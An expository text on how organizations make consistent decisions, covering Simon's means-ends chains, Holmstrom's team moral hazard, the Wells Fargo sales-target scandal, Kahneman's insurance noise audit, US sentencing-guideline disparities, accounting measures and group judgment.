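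### One goal, three levels

People in an organization can work toward a goal without all of them sharing it. Suppose an insurer's board wants to keep its coastal home insurance profitable.

| Level | End | Means |
|---|---|---|
| Board | Keep coastal home insurance profitable | Insure sturdier houses |
| Underwriting manager | Insure sturdier houses | Inspect every roof before renewing a policy |
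| Inspector | Inspect every roof before renewal | Photograph and grade the roof at 14 Harbor Road |

Each level of a hierarchy chooses a means to its goal, and that means becomes the goal of the level below. TheorizeIt's *Administrative behavior, theory of*, a summary of Simon's theory, quotes a description of hierarchy as "a congealed set of means-ends chains" that promotes consistency throughout the organization. The board can trace the reason someone is standing on a ladder in Harbor Road back to its own goal.

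The inspector need not care about the insurer's profits, or even know about the board's plan. Simon makes the same point about a shoe factory. The owner wants profit, the workers want wages and the customers want shoes, and making shoes serves all three. He concludes that the factory can have an objective without a group mind.

The chain is only as good as the factual judgments that connect its levels. If floods rather than wind cause most of the damage on this coast, the insurer could keep losing money even if the inspectors graded every roof perfectly. Everyone would be obedient and consistent, and the inspectors might be the last to learn of the mistake, because their job is to grade roofs, not to ask whether roofs matter.

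### Loyalty

Simon thought that rewards and punishments alone produce only minimal performance. He believed an organization works only if most employees spend much of their time thinking about its goals as well as their own. He called this identification, meaning that members judge options by their consequences for the group. In *Organizations and Markets* (1991), he criticized economists who tried to explain organizations through self-interest and hidden information alone and ignored authority, identification and coordination.

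Identifying with an organization also makes decisions manageable. A fire chief who had to weigh fire trucks against every other human good, including parks, would never finish deciding, and might turn the fire department into a recreation department. Because he identifies with his department, he can concentrate on fires.

But people often identify with their own unit more than with the whole organization, so the loyalty that makes each department coherent can also set departments against each other. Simon's example is the cry "Our Bureau needs more funds!" He thought this loyalty left almost any department head unable to weigh the department's financial needs against those of others, and that a large organization therefore needed a separate budget office.

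In *Markets, Bureaucracies, and Clans*, Ouchi (1980) also doubted that members often share an understanding of their organization's goals. They can lack this and still identify strongly with the organization. The inspector may be devoted to the insurer and still believe its purpose is to get people's roofs fixed. Loyalty gives her a reason to help, but she needs the chain of ends and means to know how.

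### Four surveyors and one fee

Economists more often start by assuming that people feel no loyalty. They call someone who acts on another's behalf an agent, and the person she acts for the principal. (This sense of "agent" differs from the one applied to Pettit's robot.) The principal-agent problem is the difficulty of getting the agent to act for the principal when their interests differ and the agent's conduct is hard to observe.

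A related problem arises even among equals who have no boss, as Holmstrom (1981), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed. Suppose four surveyors assess storm damage together and split the fee equally. The fee, in thousands of dollars, is the sum of their efforts:

x = e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + e₄.

Effort e costs a surveyor e²/2, in the same units as the fee, so each additional bit of effort is more tiring than the last. A small increase in effort raises the fee by the same amount and costs e times that amount, so it is worth making until e reaches 1. If all four work that hard, the fee is 4, and each receives 1 at a cost of 0.5, for a net gain of 0.5.

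But each surveyor keeps only a quarter of what her own effort adds. She therefore chooses e to maximize

e/4 − e²/2,

and stops at e = 0.25. The fee drops to 1, and each surveyor ends up only about 0.22 better off. All of them would gain if they all worked fully. But if the other three did so, the fourth could cut her effort to 0.25 and end up with about 0.78 instead of 0.5. In a team of n equal sharers, effort falls to 1/n, so the problem gets worse as the team grows.

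Dividing the fee differently won't solve this. Holmstrom proved that no rule that always pays out exactly the whole fee can make full effort an equilibrium, where nobody gains by changing only her own effort. In *Moral hazard in teams*, Border warns against a short calculus proof of this result because it covers only rules under which pay changes smoothly with output, and a team might prefer a rule with a sudden penalty.

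The same arithmetic applies to both kinds of rule. Suppose all four surveyors work fully, and then one cuts her effort from 1 to 0.9. The fee falls from 4 to 3.9, and she saves 0.5 − 0.405 = 0.095 in effort. To deter her, the rule must cut her pay by at least 0.095. But only the total is visible and any of the four could have caused the shortfall, so the rule must cut everyone's pay by that much, or 0.38 altogether. The fee has fallen by only 0.1, so the surveyors would have to throw away the other 0.28 instead of paying out the whole fee.

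The result assumes that members are indifferent to risk. Rasmusen (1987) showed that it can fail when they dislike risk. For example, a team could respond to a shortfall by drawing lots, fining the loser heavily and sharing the fine among the rest. It would still pay out the whole fee, but everyone would fear the draw. Few people would want to work under such a rule, since they could be fined even if they had done nothing wrong.

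### An owner or a monitor

Holmstrom's remedy is to bring in an owner who does none of the surveying. Suppose the owner pays each surveyor 0.6 if the fee reaches 4, and nothing if it falls short. A surveyor who expects the others to work fully will also work fully, because she earns 0.1 more than her effort costs and would lose the whole payment if she slacked at all. The surveyors could agree to a similar penalty among themselves, but after a shortfall they would rather share the 3.9 than give it up. The owner can enforce the penalty because she keeps the money. Holmstrom concluded that firms that partly separate ownership from labor have an advantage over partnerships that divide everything among those who do the work.

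The remedy has two weaknesses. If the surveyors expect each other to do nothing, nobody works, because reaching the target alone would take an effort of 4, at a cost of 8. The owner also keeps more when the team just misses the target (3.9) than when it succeeds (1.6), so she could profit by secretly bribing one surveyor to slack. The economists Mukesh Eswaran and Ashok Kotwal made this second objection in 1984.

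Alchian and Demsetz proposed watching the members instead. If a monitor can see what each surveyor contributes, she can pay each for her own effort, and each will then choose 1. The Economist's *Coase's theory of the firm* describes the firm in their account as both coordinating and monitoring a team. The monitor might slack as well, so Alchian and Demsetz proposed that she keep whatever is left after paying the others. This works best where effort is easy to see, which is more true of loading a truck than of thinking hard about a legal brief.

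Comparing members with each other can help too, but Holmstrom found that competition between them is useful only for the information it provides. If all the surveyors in a flooded district are slow, the roads are probably the cause, but a surveyor who is much slower than her neighbors probably isn't trying.

Tighter control by owners does not always help, because owners also make mistakes and pursue their own interests. In *Principal Costs*, the legal scholars Zohar Goshen and Richard Squire argue that the best structure for a firm minimizes the combined costs of control by investors and control by managers. A firm whose managers serve its shareholders perfectly may still harm everyone else. According to a 2025 post on Oxford Law Blogs, a single-minded focus on self-serving managers has created "tunnel vision" about corporations' economic power and the damage they do to outsiders.

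### Paying for what is easy to count

The surveyors had only one task, but most jobs have several, and some tasks are much easier to measure than others. Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom analyzed such jobs in 1991 and found that paying for the measured tasks can draw effort away from the unmeasured ones.

Suppose a claims handler works eight hours a day for a salary and doesn't mind how she divides them between closing files and checking that each decision is right. The value of her day is the hours she spends on one task multiplied by the hours she spends on the other, so neither task is useful alone. If her manager asks her to split the day evenly, it is worth 4 × 4 = 16. If he then offers a bonus for every file she closes, she spends all eight hours closing files, and the day is worth 8 × 0 = 0. The example is extreme, but it shows why a flat salary can be better than a bonus even when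 part of the work is easy to count.

At Wells Fargo, an American bank, thousands of employees pursued the bank's sales targets in a way that badly harmed the bank. It set branch staff targets for selling additional products to existing customers and rewarded them for meeting the targets. The bank could count new accounts much more easily than it could tell whether customers wanted them. In 2016 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found that employees had opened about 1.5 million deposit accounts and applied for about 565,000 credit cards that customers may not have authorized. According to the bureau, the suspect accounts had brought in less than $3 million in fees. The bank fired about 5,300 people over roughly five years and agreed to pay $185 million in fines.

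Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis suggests keeping incentives weak where important parts of a job are hard to measure. Wells Fargo did this in 2016, when it dropped its product sales goals for branch staff. The analysis also suggests designing jobs so that tasks that are easy to measure don't compete with tasks that aren't. For example, an insurer could pay one group by the file for routine windshield claims and pay another group a salary to investigate suspicious fires.

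Identification also limits the damage, because a handler who cares whether claims are right will check them even if nobody counts the checks. Ouchi called organizations that rely heavily on shared values "clans", and thought they were most useful where performance is hard to measure. An organization whose members shared all its goals would need no bonuses to motivate them. But people can be loyal to the wrong thing, and employees who take pride in their branch's sales figures may find it easier to excuse fake accounts.

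### Conflicts that nobody resolves

A chain of ends and means often has several conflicting goals at the top instead of one. Richard Cyert and James March argued in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) that firms commonly leave such conflicts unresolved. They saw a firm as a coalition whose members make separate demands, such as enough sales, steady production and an acceptable profit. Each department works on its own part of the problem, and the firm looks for decisions that meet each goal well enough instead of ranking the goals.

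They also found that firms attend to conflicting goals one at a time. The sales department wants to give customers whatever they ask for, while the factory wants long, steady production runs. A firm may satisfy customers until the factory's costs become alarming, then smooth out production until customers complain, without ever deciding how much of one is worth giving up for the other. Spare resources make this easier. In a good year the firm can pay for both overtime and large stocks, but in a bad year it may have to choose.

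Such a firm may or may not be coherent. Simon thought that an organization's decisions combine conflicting goals even when nobody intends them to. His example is a recreation department that tries to improve children's health, occupy their free time and prevent delinquency. If it spends most of its money on athletics for teenage boys, that choice gives each goal a particular weight, whatever the department's administrator believes.

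But one year's program always implies some set of weights. The department is coherent only if later choices imply roughly the same weights, or if its circumstances explain the change. The same test applies to Cyert and March's firm. Suppose it pays for overtime whenever customers wait more than six weeks, and stops whenever overtime exceeds a tenth of the wage bill. Its policy alternates in response to the situation, much as a driver switches between the accelerator and the brake. Such a firm can be fairly coherent even though its managers never discuss how to trade one goal against the other.

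Now suppose the firm's policy depends on who complained last. With the same backlog and costs, it pays for overtime after a call from the sales director and stops after a call from the factory manager. No stable ranking explains these choices. If it also hires and fires workers each time, it keeps spending money to end up where it started, like the driver who traded her hatchback in a circle. Since both firms alternate between policies, a researcher would need to compare decisions made in similar circumstances after different complaints to tell them apart.

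### What the top does not hear

So far we have assumed that managers know what is going on below them. Simon stressed that many of the facts a decision needs change quickly, and that often only the people doing the work can observe them. He also wrote that messages from headquarters very often get lost on their way to the staff who should act on them.

Oliver Williamson argued in 1967 that firms cannot grow indefinitely because losses of control accumulate with every layer of hierarchy. If each layer carries out 90 percent of what the layer above intends, about 59 percent (0.9⁵) of the original intention survives after five layers. The same arithmetic applies to reports traveling upward if each manager leaves out a tenth of what matters.

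People also have reasons to leave out particular things. In a 1962 study of managers in three industrial companies, William Read asked subordinates and their superiors which problems gave the subordinate the most difficulty. The more strongly a subordinate wanted promotion, the less the two tended to agree, particularly if he did not trust his superior. This is a correlation, and some of the disagreement may have come from superiors who weren't listening, but it fits the explanation that ambitious people hide their difficulties from whoever decides their promotion.

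Something similar happened at Wells Fargo on a larger scale. An investigation for the bank's independent directors reported in 2017 that management had not accurately conveyed the extent of the problem to the board. The directors first learned from the September 2016 settlements that the bank had fired about 5,300 people. An organization cannot correct a bad incentive that its leaders don't know about, and the people who benefit from it often write the reports.

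One response is to pay managers for accurate reports. In *Incentives in Teams*, Groves (1973) found pay rules that lead the managers of an organization's units to report truthfully and decide well. Suppose an insurer has $1 million to invest in one of two regions. It would earn $300,000 in the north and $500,000 in the south, but only the regional managers know this. If the insurer pays each manager a share of her own region's profit, both will exaggerate how much the investment would earn in their regions.

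The insurer could instead pay each manager a share of her own region's actual profit plus the profit that the other manager forecasts for the other region. If the northern manager reports honestly, the money goes south and her share is based on $500,000. If she exaggerates enough to get the money, her share is based on only the $300,000 that her region really earns, so she earns more by being honest. But the two could still cheat together, since each can raise the other's pay by inflating her own forecast. The rule also requires a result that the firm can measure in money, so the board of Wells Fargo could not have used it to find out how many customers wanted their accounts.

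### Would a more equal firm be a better agent?

People hide problems from those who have power over them, so sharing that power more equally might help. In *Group Agency and Egalitarian Corporate Structure*, Kwok and Li (2026) examine this question using List and Pettit's standards for designing group agents, together with findings from sociology and organizational studies. The standards include the quality of a group's judgments, incentive compatibility (whether members have reason to do what the group's procedures require), and control (how power over decisions is divided between the group and individuals). Kwok and Li argue that the link between being a good corporate agent and having an egalitarian structure is "non-contingent", meaning it is more than an accident of circumstances.

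Read's results support part of this, since a subordinate has less to hide from someone who doesn't control his career. But "non-contingent" is a strong word for a conclusion that draws on empirical findings, which may hold for some tasks and workforces but not others. Simon's reasons for hierarchy also still apply, because an egalitarian firm needs one design for its boat and some way to end debates about it.

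Holmstrom's theorem is a problem for a firm that relies on equal profit shares to motivate its staff, because each member's effort shrinks as the firm grows. It is much less of a problem for a firm that gives its members equal votes. The four surveyors, for example, could elect a monitor, let her pay each of them according to the work they did, and vote her out if she played favorites.

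## How do rules, records and accounts make decisions consistent?

Two roof inspectors may give the same roof different grades, even if a bonus makes both eager to do good work. An insurer that wants matching grades has to tell both inspectors what counts as a bad roof. Such rules mainly reduce noise. Written records help an organization stay consistent over time, and accounts help it choose consistently among activities that have little in common.

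### The office and the person

The German sociologist Max Weber gave the classic account of bureaucracy in the early twentieth century. According to *Weberian Bureaucracy* (2021), officials in his model follow written rules, divide the work clearly, and get their posts through qualifications and performance. They also keep their households strictly separate from their profession, so they have to live on a salary. A tax collector who kept a share of what he collected, or who had bought his post and meant to leave it to his son, would have private reasons to treat some taxpayers differently from others.

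Each office has a fixed competence, the set of matters it decides. New Learning Online's *Max Weber on Bureaucracy* reprints a passage in which Weber says that higher offices supervise lower ones and that people can appeal a lower office's decision to the office above. But he adds, in the extract in Oregon State University's *Bureaucracy*, that a superior normally does not take over a subordinate's work. This makes it harder for people to get a better decision by seeking out a friendlier official. Weber found the same structure in private companies.

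A modern office also works from written files and preserves them. The files stay when an official leaves, so if a tax inspector retires halfway through a dispute, her successor can use the letters on file to continue it. Weber noticed that the office, filled by one official after another, tends to outlast the task that justified it.

A written rule makes decisions consistent only on the points it specifies. The rule "pay the cost of repainting one room" leaves a claims handler little to decide, unlike "pay a reasonable amount", which leaves almost everything to her judgment.

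### Routines and memory

Much of what organizations do consistently isn't in any rulebook. Nelson and Winter (1982), in *An evolutionary theory of economic change*, made the routine, a regular way of getting something done, the basic unit of their account of firms. When a pipe bursts in a customer's house, one clerk at the insurer logs the call, another books a plumber, an adjuster estimates the damage, and the accounts department pays. Each knows her own part and what triggers it, but perhaps nobody could describe the whole sequence. Nelson and Winter argued that a firm's capabilities lie in its routines, and that much of the knowledge involved is tacit: people can use it but can't fully put it into words. That makes routines persistent and hard to copy exactly.

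A new clerk learns her part of a routine by working next to people who know theirs, so the routine can outlast everyone who devised it. Nelson and Winter also thought that a routine works as a truce among members whose interests conflict. The clerk and the adjuster may each believe that the other should do more of the work, but they don't reopen the argument with every claim for a burst pipe.

Levitt and March (1988), a review of research on organizational learning, observed that routines pass on lessons from past events to people who don't know about the events. Suppose the insurer stopped accepting photographs as proof that a customer owned a necklace after a fraud in 1996. Its handlers still demand receipts, though none of them has heard of the fraud, so the insurer is acting on an experience that none of its current members had. But the handlers also can't judge whether the old reason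 still holds, and Levitt and March warned that an organization's memory can be jumbled or lost. They also described a "competency trap", in which an organization gets decent results from an inferior procedure, keeps practicing it, and never gains enough experience with a better one to make it worth using. Such an organization is consistent over time, but only because it keeps repeating the same procedure.

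Files can make decisions more consistent by letting people compare a new decision with an old one. According to *Noise*, an article in the *Harvard Business Review*, professionals often contradict their own earlier judgments when they see the same data again. An underwriter who looks up what the firm charged a similar customer last year will at least know whether her price differs.

### Fifty underwriters and the same files

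The psychologist Daniel Kahneman proposed what he later called a noise audit while advising an insurance company. *Noise* (2021), his book with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, made the result famous. In a talk quoted in Conversable Economist's *Bias has been overestimated at the expense of noise* (2019), Kahneman said that the company wrote realistic, routine cases about insuring financial firms against fraud. About 50 underwriters (Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our big problem* gives the number as 48) read the cases and each put a dollar value on them. Because they all read the same cases, the cases could not explain any differences between their answers, and nobody needed to know the correct premium to measure those differences.

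Kahneman measured the noise by taking two underwriters at random and dividing the difference between their premiums for the same case by the average of the two. Quotes of $38,000 and $42,000, for example, differ by 10 percent, which is about what the company's executives expected, Kahneman told Contagious' *Expert Perspectives*. The median difference was 55 percent, equivalent to quotes of $29,000 and $51,000. Claims adjusters who valued identical claims differed by a median of 43 percent. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* reports both medians and adds that 828 senior executives in a variety of industries also gave a median guess of 10 percent.

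These results come from one company, and the underwriters worked separately and on paper. If they normally consulted each other before quoting, the prices customers saw would have varied less. But the errors would not cancel out, because the company loses customers when it quotes too high and loses money on the customers it wins when it quotes too low.

The executives could easily miss this, since two underwriters rarely price the same customer. The article *Noise* notes that the company had completely ignored consistency until the audit. It also argues that simple formulas often predict better than experts mainly because a formula always gives the same output for the same input. But people still have to supply the input. If one underwriter rates a bank's security "good" and another rates it "fair", they will get different premiums from the same formula.

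### Judges with and without a grid

The United States imposed sentencing guidelines on federal judges and made them optional 17 years later, which was close to an experiment on rules. Before the guidelines, judges had wide discretion. In a 1974 study, researchers sent identical reports on a set of defendants to 50 judges in and around New York. For one defendant, the sentences ranged from 3 years in prison to 20 years and a $65,000 fine. The judges answered by mail without seeing the defendants, and some made different assumptions about parole, so the study may exaggerate how much they differed in court.

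The guidelines took effect in November 1987. They center on a grid of 258 boxes, with the seriousness of the offense on one axis and the defendant's criminal record on the other. Each box gives a narrow sentencing range, such as 41 to 51 months. Judges could depart from the range only if the case was atypical, or if the defendant had helped prosecutors and they agreed to the departure.

*Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) examined 77,201 cases from 26 court offices. Many courts assign cases to judges at random. Over many cases, each judge in a courthouse should therefore get a similar mix of crimes and defendants, so a lasting difference between two judges' average sentences must come from the judges. In 1986 and 1987, the expected difference between two judges in the same office was about 17 percent of the average sentence, or 4.9 months. From 1988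 to 1993, it was about 11 percent, or 3.9 months. The difference fell proportionally less in months because sentences had become longer.

Individual judges were fairly steady before the guidelines. A judge's harshness in one two-year period correlated at 0.70 to 0.75 with her harshness two years later. Much of the disparity therefore came from judges who each had a stable standard but disagreed with each other. In this respect the court system was less coherent than its members, and a common rule could make it more coherent without making any individual judge more consistent.

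The guidelines may not explain the whole drop. Congress had introduced mandatory minimum sentences for drug crimes in 1986, and Anderson and colleagues suspected that these contributed substantially. Judges also still used the old law to sentence about half of the defendants in cases filed in 1988 and 1989. In the most cautious comparison, which followed the same judges from 1986–87 to 1989–90, the expected difference between judges fell only from about 17 to 13 percent, and chance could explain a drop of that size.

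The study also compares only averages, which can hide disagreement. If one judge gives 30 months for a fraud and 50 for a robbery, and another does the reverse, their averages match, but they disagree about both crimes. The underwriters' audit would detect this kind of noise because all the underwriters priced the same files.

In January 2005, the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Booker* that the guidelines were only advisory. Two more rulings in December 2007 gave judges further freedom. Yang (2013) again used random assignment to measure how disparities between judges changed, in *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime*. The table compares an average judge with one who is a standard deviation harsher (for sentence length in months) or more lenient (for sentences below the guideline range). The last column excludes reductions that prosecutors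 requested for defendants who had helped them.

| Period | Status of the guidelines | Extra months, all cases | Extra months, cases without a mandatory minimum | Extra chance of a sentence below the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2000 – Apr 2003 | Mandatory | 2.6 | 1.6 | 4.3 points |
| May 2003 – Jan 2005 | Mandatory, with stricter review of departures | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3.2 points |
| Jan 2005 – Nov 2007 | Advisory | 4.7 | 2.4 | 5.9 points |
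| Dec 2007 – Sep 2009 | Advisory, with weaker review | 5.3 | 3.3 | 7.4 points |

Yang concluded that disparities had doubled. But about half of the increase across all cases, and nearly all of it in cases without a mandatory minimum, came before *Booker*, while the guidelines still bound judges. The figures on sentence length are therefore weak evidence that the ruling caused the increase. The last column, which shows how much judges differed in how often they went below the range, is more convincing. They differed least when appeal courts reviewed such decisions most strictly, and the gap more than doubled after the guidelines became advisory.

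Habit seems to have preserved some of the old uniformity in sentencing. Yang (2014) studied nearly 400,000 defendants and found that judges who joined the bench after *Booker* appeared less anchored to the guidelines than those who had worked under the mandatory system. *Free at Last* (Yang 2015) found that racial disparities after the ruling were also larger among the newer judges. If the older judges stay close to the guidelines because they once had to follow them, the effect will fade as they retire.

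The U.S. Sentencing Commission later studied 30 cities and found that variation among judges had grown in 25 of them after *Booker*. Philadelphia had the widest spread between its harshest and most lenient judges, at 63.8 percentage points, and Oklahoma City had the narrowest, at 6.9. Law360 reports that Oklahoma City's spread had been 32.1 points just after the ruling. Its judges became more alike as they moved away from the guidelines, going from an average of 1 percent below the guideline minimum to more than 19 percent below over the same years. The city had only six or seven judges, so one retirement might account for much of this, but they may also have converged on a standard of their own.

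### Discretion moves elsewhere

A rule that binds one official gives more influence to whoever supplies the facts. Under the mandatory guidelines, a drug sentence depended heavily on the charge and the quantity of drugs, so a prosecutor could do much to determine it, as could an undercover agent by deciding how much to buy. Anderson and colleagues point out that prosecutors' offices differed widely. In 1994, judges in eastern Pennsylvania reduced sentences in 49.3 percent of cases because the defendant had helped prosecutors. In Connecticut, where a committee had to approve each request for such a reduction, the figure was 8.5 percent. Yang's published article suggests that prosecutors also based the decision to seek a mandatory minimum partly on which judge had the case.

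The system before the guidelines may have been more consistent than its judges' sentences suggest. Parole officials decided how long prisoners actually served, and they had their own grid, which may have evened out some differences between judges. Congress abolished parole in the same law that created the guidelines. Anderson and colleagues measured the sentences that judges announced, so their figures don't show how much more equal time served became.

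### One measure for unlike activities

A company has to compare things as different as a call center, a fleet of cars and a portfolio of bonds. Accounts make this possible by expressing them all in money.

In double-entry bookkeeping, which Italian merchants used by the fourteenth century, a clerk records every transaction in at least two accounts. If the insurer buys a car for $20,000 in cash, the clerk adds $20,000 to vehicles and subtracts $20,000 from cash. If it borrows $50,000, she adds $50,000 to both cash and debts. After each transaction is recorded, what the company owns must still equal what it owes to lenders plus what belongs to its owners. If she writes $2,000 instead of $20,000 in one of the accounts, the totals no longer match and she knows to look for a mistake. Like the secretary who told the insurer's directors that their votes conflicted, the method reveals inconsistencies,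 but only arithmetic ones. The books still balance if someone leaves out a purchase or lists a worthless building at full price.

Budgets measure plans in money. A company that gives each of forty departments a spending limit can let them choose separately and still know that it can afford the total. The limits can also distort when departments spend, because a department that loses whatever it hasn't spent by the end of the year has more reason to spend in December than in March. Jeffrey Liebman and Neale Mahoney found in 2017 that US federal agencies spent almost five times as much on purchases in the last week of the fiscal year as in an average week, and that the information technology projects they bought in that week were of lower quality.

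To compare whole businesses, an executive at the American explosives maker DuPont, Donaldson Brown, devised a formula shortly before the First World War:

return on investment = profit / capital = (profit / sales) × (sales / capital).

The first ratio on the right is the margin, and the second is the turnover. A jeweler might keep 20 cents of every dollar of sales but need a dollar of capital for every dollar of annual sales. A grocer might keep only 2 cents but sell $10 of goods a year for every dollar of capital. Both earn 20 percent a year on their capital. If the grocer's return falls, the formula helps the owner see whether prices are too low or stock is sitting too long.

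### A good measure and a bad choice

A firm that judges its managers by return on investment can choose the worse of two projects. Suppose a chemical company judges its division managers this way and pays 10 percent a year for its capital. The paint division earns 20 percent and the plastics division 8 percent. Each division could invest another $5 million.

| | Paint | Plastics |
|---|---|---|
| Capital now | $10 million | $10 million |
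| Profit now | $2 million | $0.8 million |
| Return now | 20% | 8% |
| Return on the new project | 15% | 9% |
| Division's return with the project | 18.3% | 8.3% |

The paint manager turns her project down because it would lower her average return, while the plastics manager accepts his because it would raise his. After paying for capital, the company loses $50,000 a year on the plastics project and misses a gain of $250,000 a year on the paint project. Both managers apply the same test correctly, but the company acts as if it preferred the loss to the gain.

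The fault lies in the test. A division with profit P and capital K improves its return by adding a project of size I and return r only if

(P + rI) / (K + I) > P / K,

which is true exactly when r is greater than P/K, the division's current return. Each manager therefore uses her own hurdle, 20 percent in one case and 8 in the other, when the company's hurdle is 10.

The remedy is to charge each division for its capital and judge it by the profit that remains, which accountants call residual income. At a charge of 10 percent, the paint project raises its division's residual income from $1 million to $1.25 million, so the manager now wants it. The plastics project lowers its division's residual income from −$0.2 million to −$0.25 million, so the manager refuses it. A project that returns r on an investment of I adds rI − 0.1I to residual income, which is positive whenever r exceeds 10 percent.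 Both divisions now face the same 10 percent threshold, whatever they earned before.

The charge is only as good as the rate and asset values used to calculate it. A company that applies one rate to every division will favor its riskier projects, for which investors would demand more than 10 percent. If the accountants have already written off most of a plant's cost, its manager is charged little for the capital in it. Replacing it with a better plant could cut her residual income for several years, so she may keep the old one if she expects to move on soon.

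### Accounts as persuasion

Weber and the economist Werner Sombart gave double-entry bookkeeping a large part in the rise of capitalism because it let merchants calculate profit. The sociologists Bruce Carruthers and Wendy Espeland argued in 1991 that the books also served to persuade partners, lenders and courts that a merchant's dealings were honest. Many early merchants who kept double-entry books seldom balanced them, so they can't have relied much on the books to work out their profits. Luca Pacioli, whose 1494 treatise contained the first printed description of the method, told merchants to begin their books in the name of God. Later audiences cared more about whether a business was rational, and well-kept accounts could reassure them too.

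Accounts can both guide an owner's decisions and persuade lenders, since a lender has more reason to trust figures that the owner uses herself. But if accounts can serve to persuade outsiders, tidy books are weak evidence of a coherent firm. A chief executive may decide on a merger first and ask for the calculations afterwards. To find out whether the numbers guide her decisions, a researcher would have to look for projects that she wanted but dropped because the numbers were bad.

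### Simplifying what you govern

Governments have to be able to compare millions of people and places to treat them by the same rules. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist James Scott argued that they do this by making society "legible", or reducing it to a few features that officials can record and compare from a distance. Permanent surnames, standard measures and land registers helped officials tax and conscript people they had never met.

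France, for example, once taxed all houses alike by their doors and windows. An assessor could count these from the street, and the count was a fair guide to the size of a house. Owners responded by building darker houses with fewer openings, and Scott reports that this harmed the health of country people for more than a century.

Scott's best-known example is forestry. In the late eighteenth century, foresters in Prussia and Saxony wanted to predict how much timber a forest would yield, so they began to replace mixed woodland with rows of same-age trees of a single species, often Norway spruce. A crew with little training could then follow the same instructions anywhere, and the accounts matched the trees. The first generation grew well. Many later ones grew worse, partly because the foresters had cleared away the undergrowth, dead wood and variety of species that kept the soil fertile,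 none of which their records tracked.

### What uniform treatment costs

A rule can produce the same decision in cases that should be decided differently. Suppose that half of an insurer's kitchen-fire claims should be paid $4,000 and the other half $8,000. If the insurer pays $6,000 for every kitchen fire, its decisions contain no noise, but each is wrong by $2,000. Adjusters who can tell the two kinds of fire apart, but err at random by $1,000 in either direction, are noisy but always closer to the right amount. The flat payment is better only when the adjusters' typical error exceeds $2,000. The adjusters in Kahneman's audit disagreed so much that a crude rule might have beaten them, but the audit could not show this because it did not establish the right amount for each claim.

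A finer rule could pay $4,000 for one kind of fire and $8,000 for the other. The sentencing grid draws similarly fine distinctions with its 258 boxes, and judges complained that the system was both arbitrary and too complex for victims and defendants to understand. Yet *Booker v. United States and Its Place in the History of Federal Sentencing Law and Policy* criticizes the guidelines for still resting almost entirely on the offense, twenty years after the ruling, and setting aside most facts about the offender. Two people who carried the same drugs and have the same record land in the same box, even if one did it for the money and the other to support a sick parent.

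Organizations usually allow exceptions for atypical cases. The Sentencing Commission let judges depart from the mandatory guidelines in such cases and expected them to do so only rarely, but by the mid-1990s they departed in 10 to 12 percent of cases. Each judge had to decide which cases were atypical, and some found many more than others did.

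## Do groups choose more consistently than individuals?

Rules and records help people who work separately make similar decisions. An organization can also have several people decide a question together, as an appeal court or a hiring panel does. Economists and psychologists have tested the effects of deciding together by giving the same tasks to individuals and to small groups.

### What pooling can fix

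Suppose three judges each reach the right verdict in 80 percent of cases and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right if all three judges are right (0.8³ = 0.512) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384), which adds up to 89.6 percent of cases. The panel is also more consistent than a single judge. Two of these judges hearing the same case separately would agree 68 percent of the time, while two separate panels of three would agree 81 percent.

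These gains depend on the judges making their errors independently. If all three learned the law from the same flawed textbook and go wrong on the same cases, the majority is right 80 percent of the time, no more often than each judge alone. Voting among copies of one AI model likewise doesn't improve accuracy if the copies share their errors. Judges with identical errors would also agree on every case, so a group's agreement is weak evidence that it is right. And if each judge is right only 40 percent of the time, voting lowers accuracy, to 35.2 percent for a majority of three independent judges.

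Averaging has the same limit. Suppose several adjusters estimate the cost of a roof repair that will really cost $10,000. Adjuster i's estimate is

xᵢ = 10,000 + b + eᵢ,

where b is an error that all the adjusters share and eᵢ is her own. The average of n estimates is

10,000 + b + (e₁ + … + eₙ)/n.

Averaging the adjusters' estimates partly cancels their individual errors. If those errors are independent and typically about $2,000, averaging four estimates reduces the typical error from this source to $1,000, and averaging a hundred reduces it to $200. But averaging doesn't reduce a bias that all the adjusters share. If they all use an old price list that makes each estimate $1,500 too low, the average is also $1,500 too low, however many adjusters take part.

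Discussion could remove the bias if one adjuster knows that prices have risen and says so. But groups tend to repeat what most members already know and neglect what only a few know, according to the review *Are Groups more Rational than Individuals?* (Kugler, Kausel and Kocher, 2012). Another review, *Bias in judgement* (Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer, 1996), is often cited for the finding that groups sometimes weaken their members' biases, sometimes amplify them, and sometimes reproduce them.

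### One signature or two

An organization can also choose how to combine its members' judgments. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared two arrangements, which they called hierarchy and polyarchy. In a hierarchy, a project needs approval at each level. In a polyarchy, any unit can approve a project on its own, so an inventor whom one bank turns down can try another.

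Suppose each reviewer approves 80 percent of good projects and 30 percent of bad ones, and reviewers make mistakes independently. The table adds a committee of three that decides by majority. The last two columns show how often a project would get the same decision if submitted twice to different reviewers.

| Who must approve | Good projects approved | Bad projects approved | Same decision twice, good project | Same decision twice, bad project |
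|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80% | 30% | 68% | 58% |
| Both of two | 64% | 9% | 54% | 84% |
| Either of two | 96% | 51% | 92% | 50% |
| Two of three | 90% | 22% | 81% | 66% |

Requiring two signatures to approve a project makes an organization reject bad projects more consistently but approve good ones less consistently. Requiring only one of the two has the opposite effect. Sah and Stiglitz (1985) write in *Human fallibility and economic organization* that organizations differ systematically in the kinds of errors they make.

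The better arrangement depends on how much each kind of error costs. Out of 100 good and 100 bad projects, requiring a second signature blocks 21 more bad projects but also 16 more good ones. If a bad project loses $1 million and a good one earns $1 million, the second signature saves the firm a net $5 million. If a good project earns $2 million, the second signature costs more than it saves, and the firm would do better to let either reviewer approve a project alone.

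The committee of three does better than a single reviewer on both kinds of project but takes up more people's time, a drawback that Sah and Stiglitz (1988) note in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*. The calculation also depends on every reviewer examining the project herself. If the second reviewer signs whatever the first has approved, as people often do when they accept someone's authority, the firm pays two reviewers but makes the same decisions it would with one.

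### Tougher bargainers

Most experiments don't measure the noise these calculations describe. Many use games, in which each side's payoff depends on what the other side does. Kugler and colleagues reviewed about 25 years of such experiments and concluded that groups usually behave more like the rational, self-interested players of game theory than individuals do.

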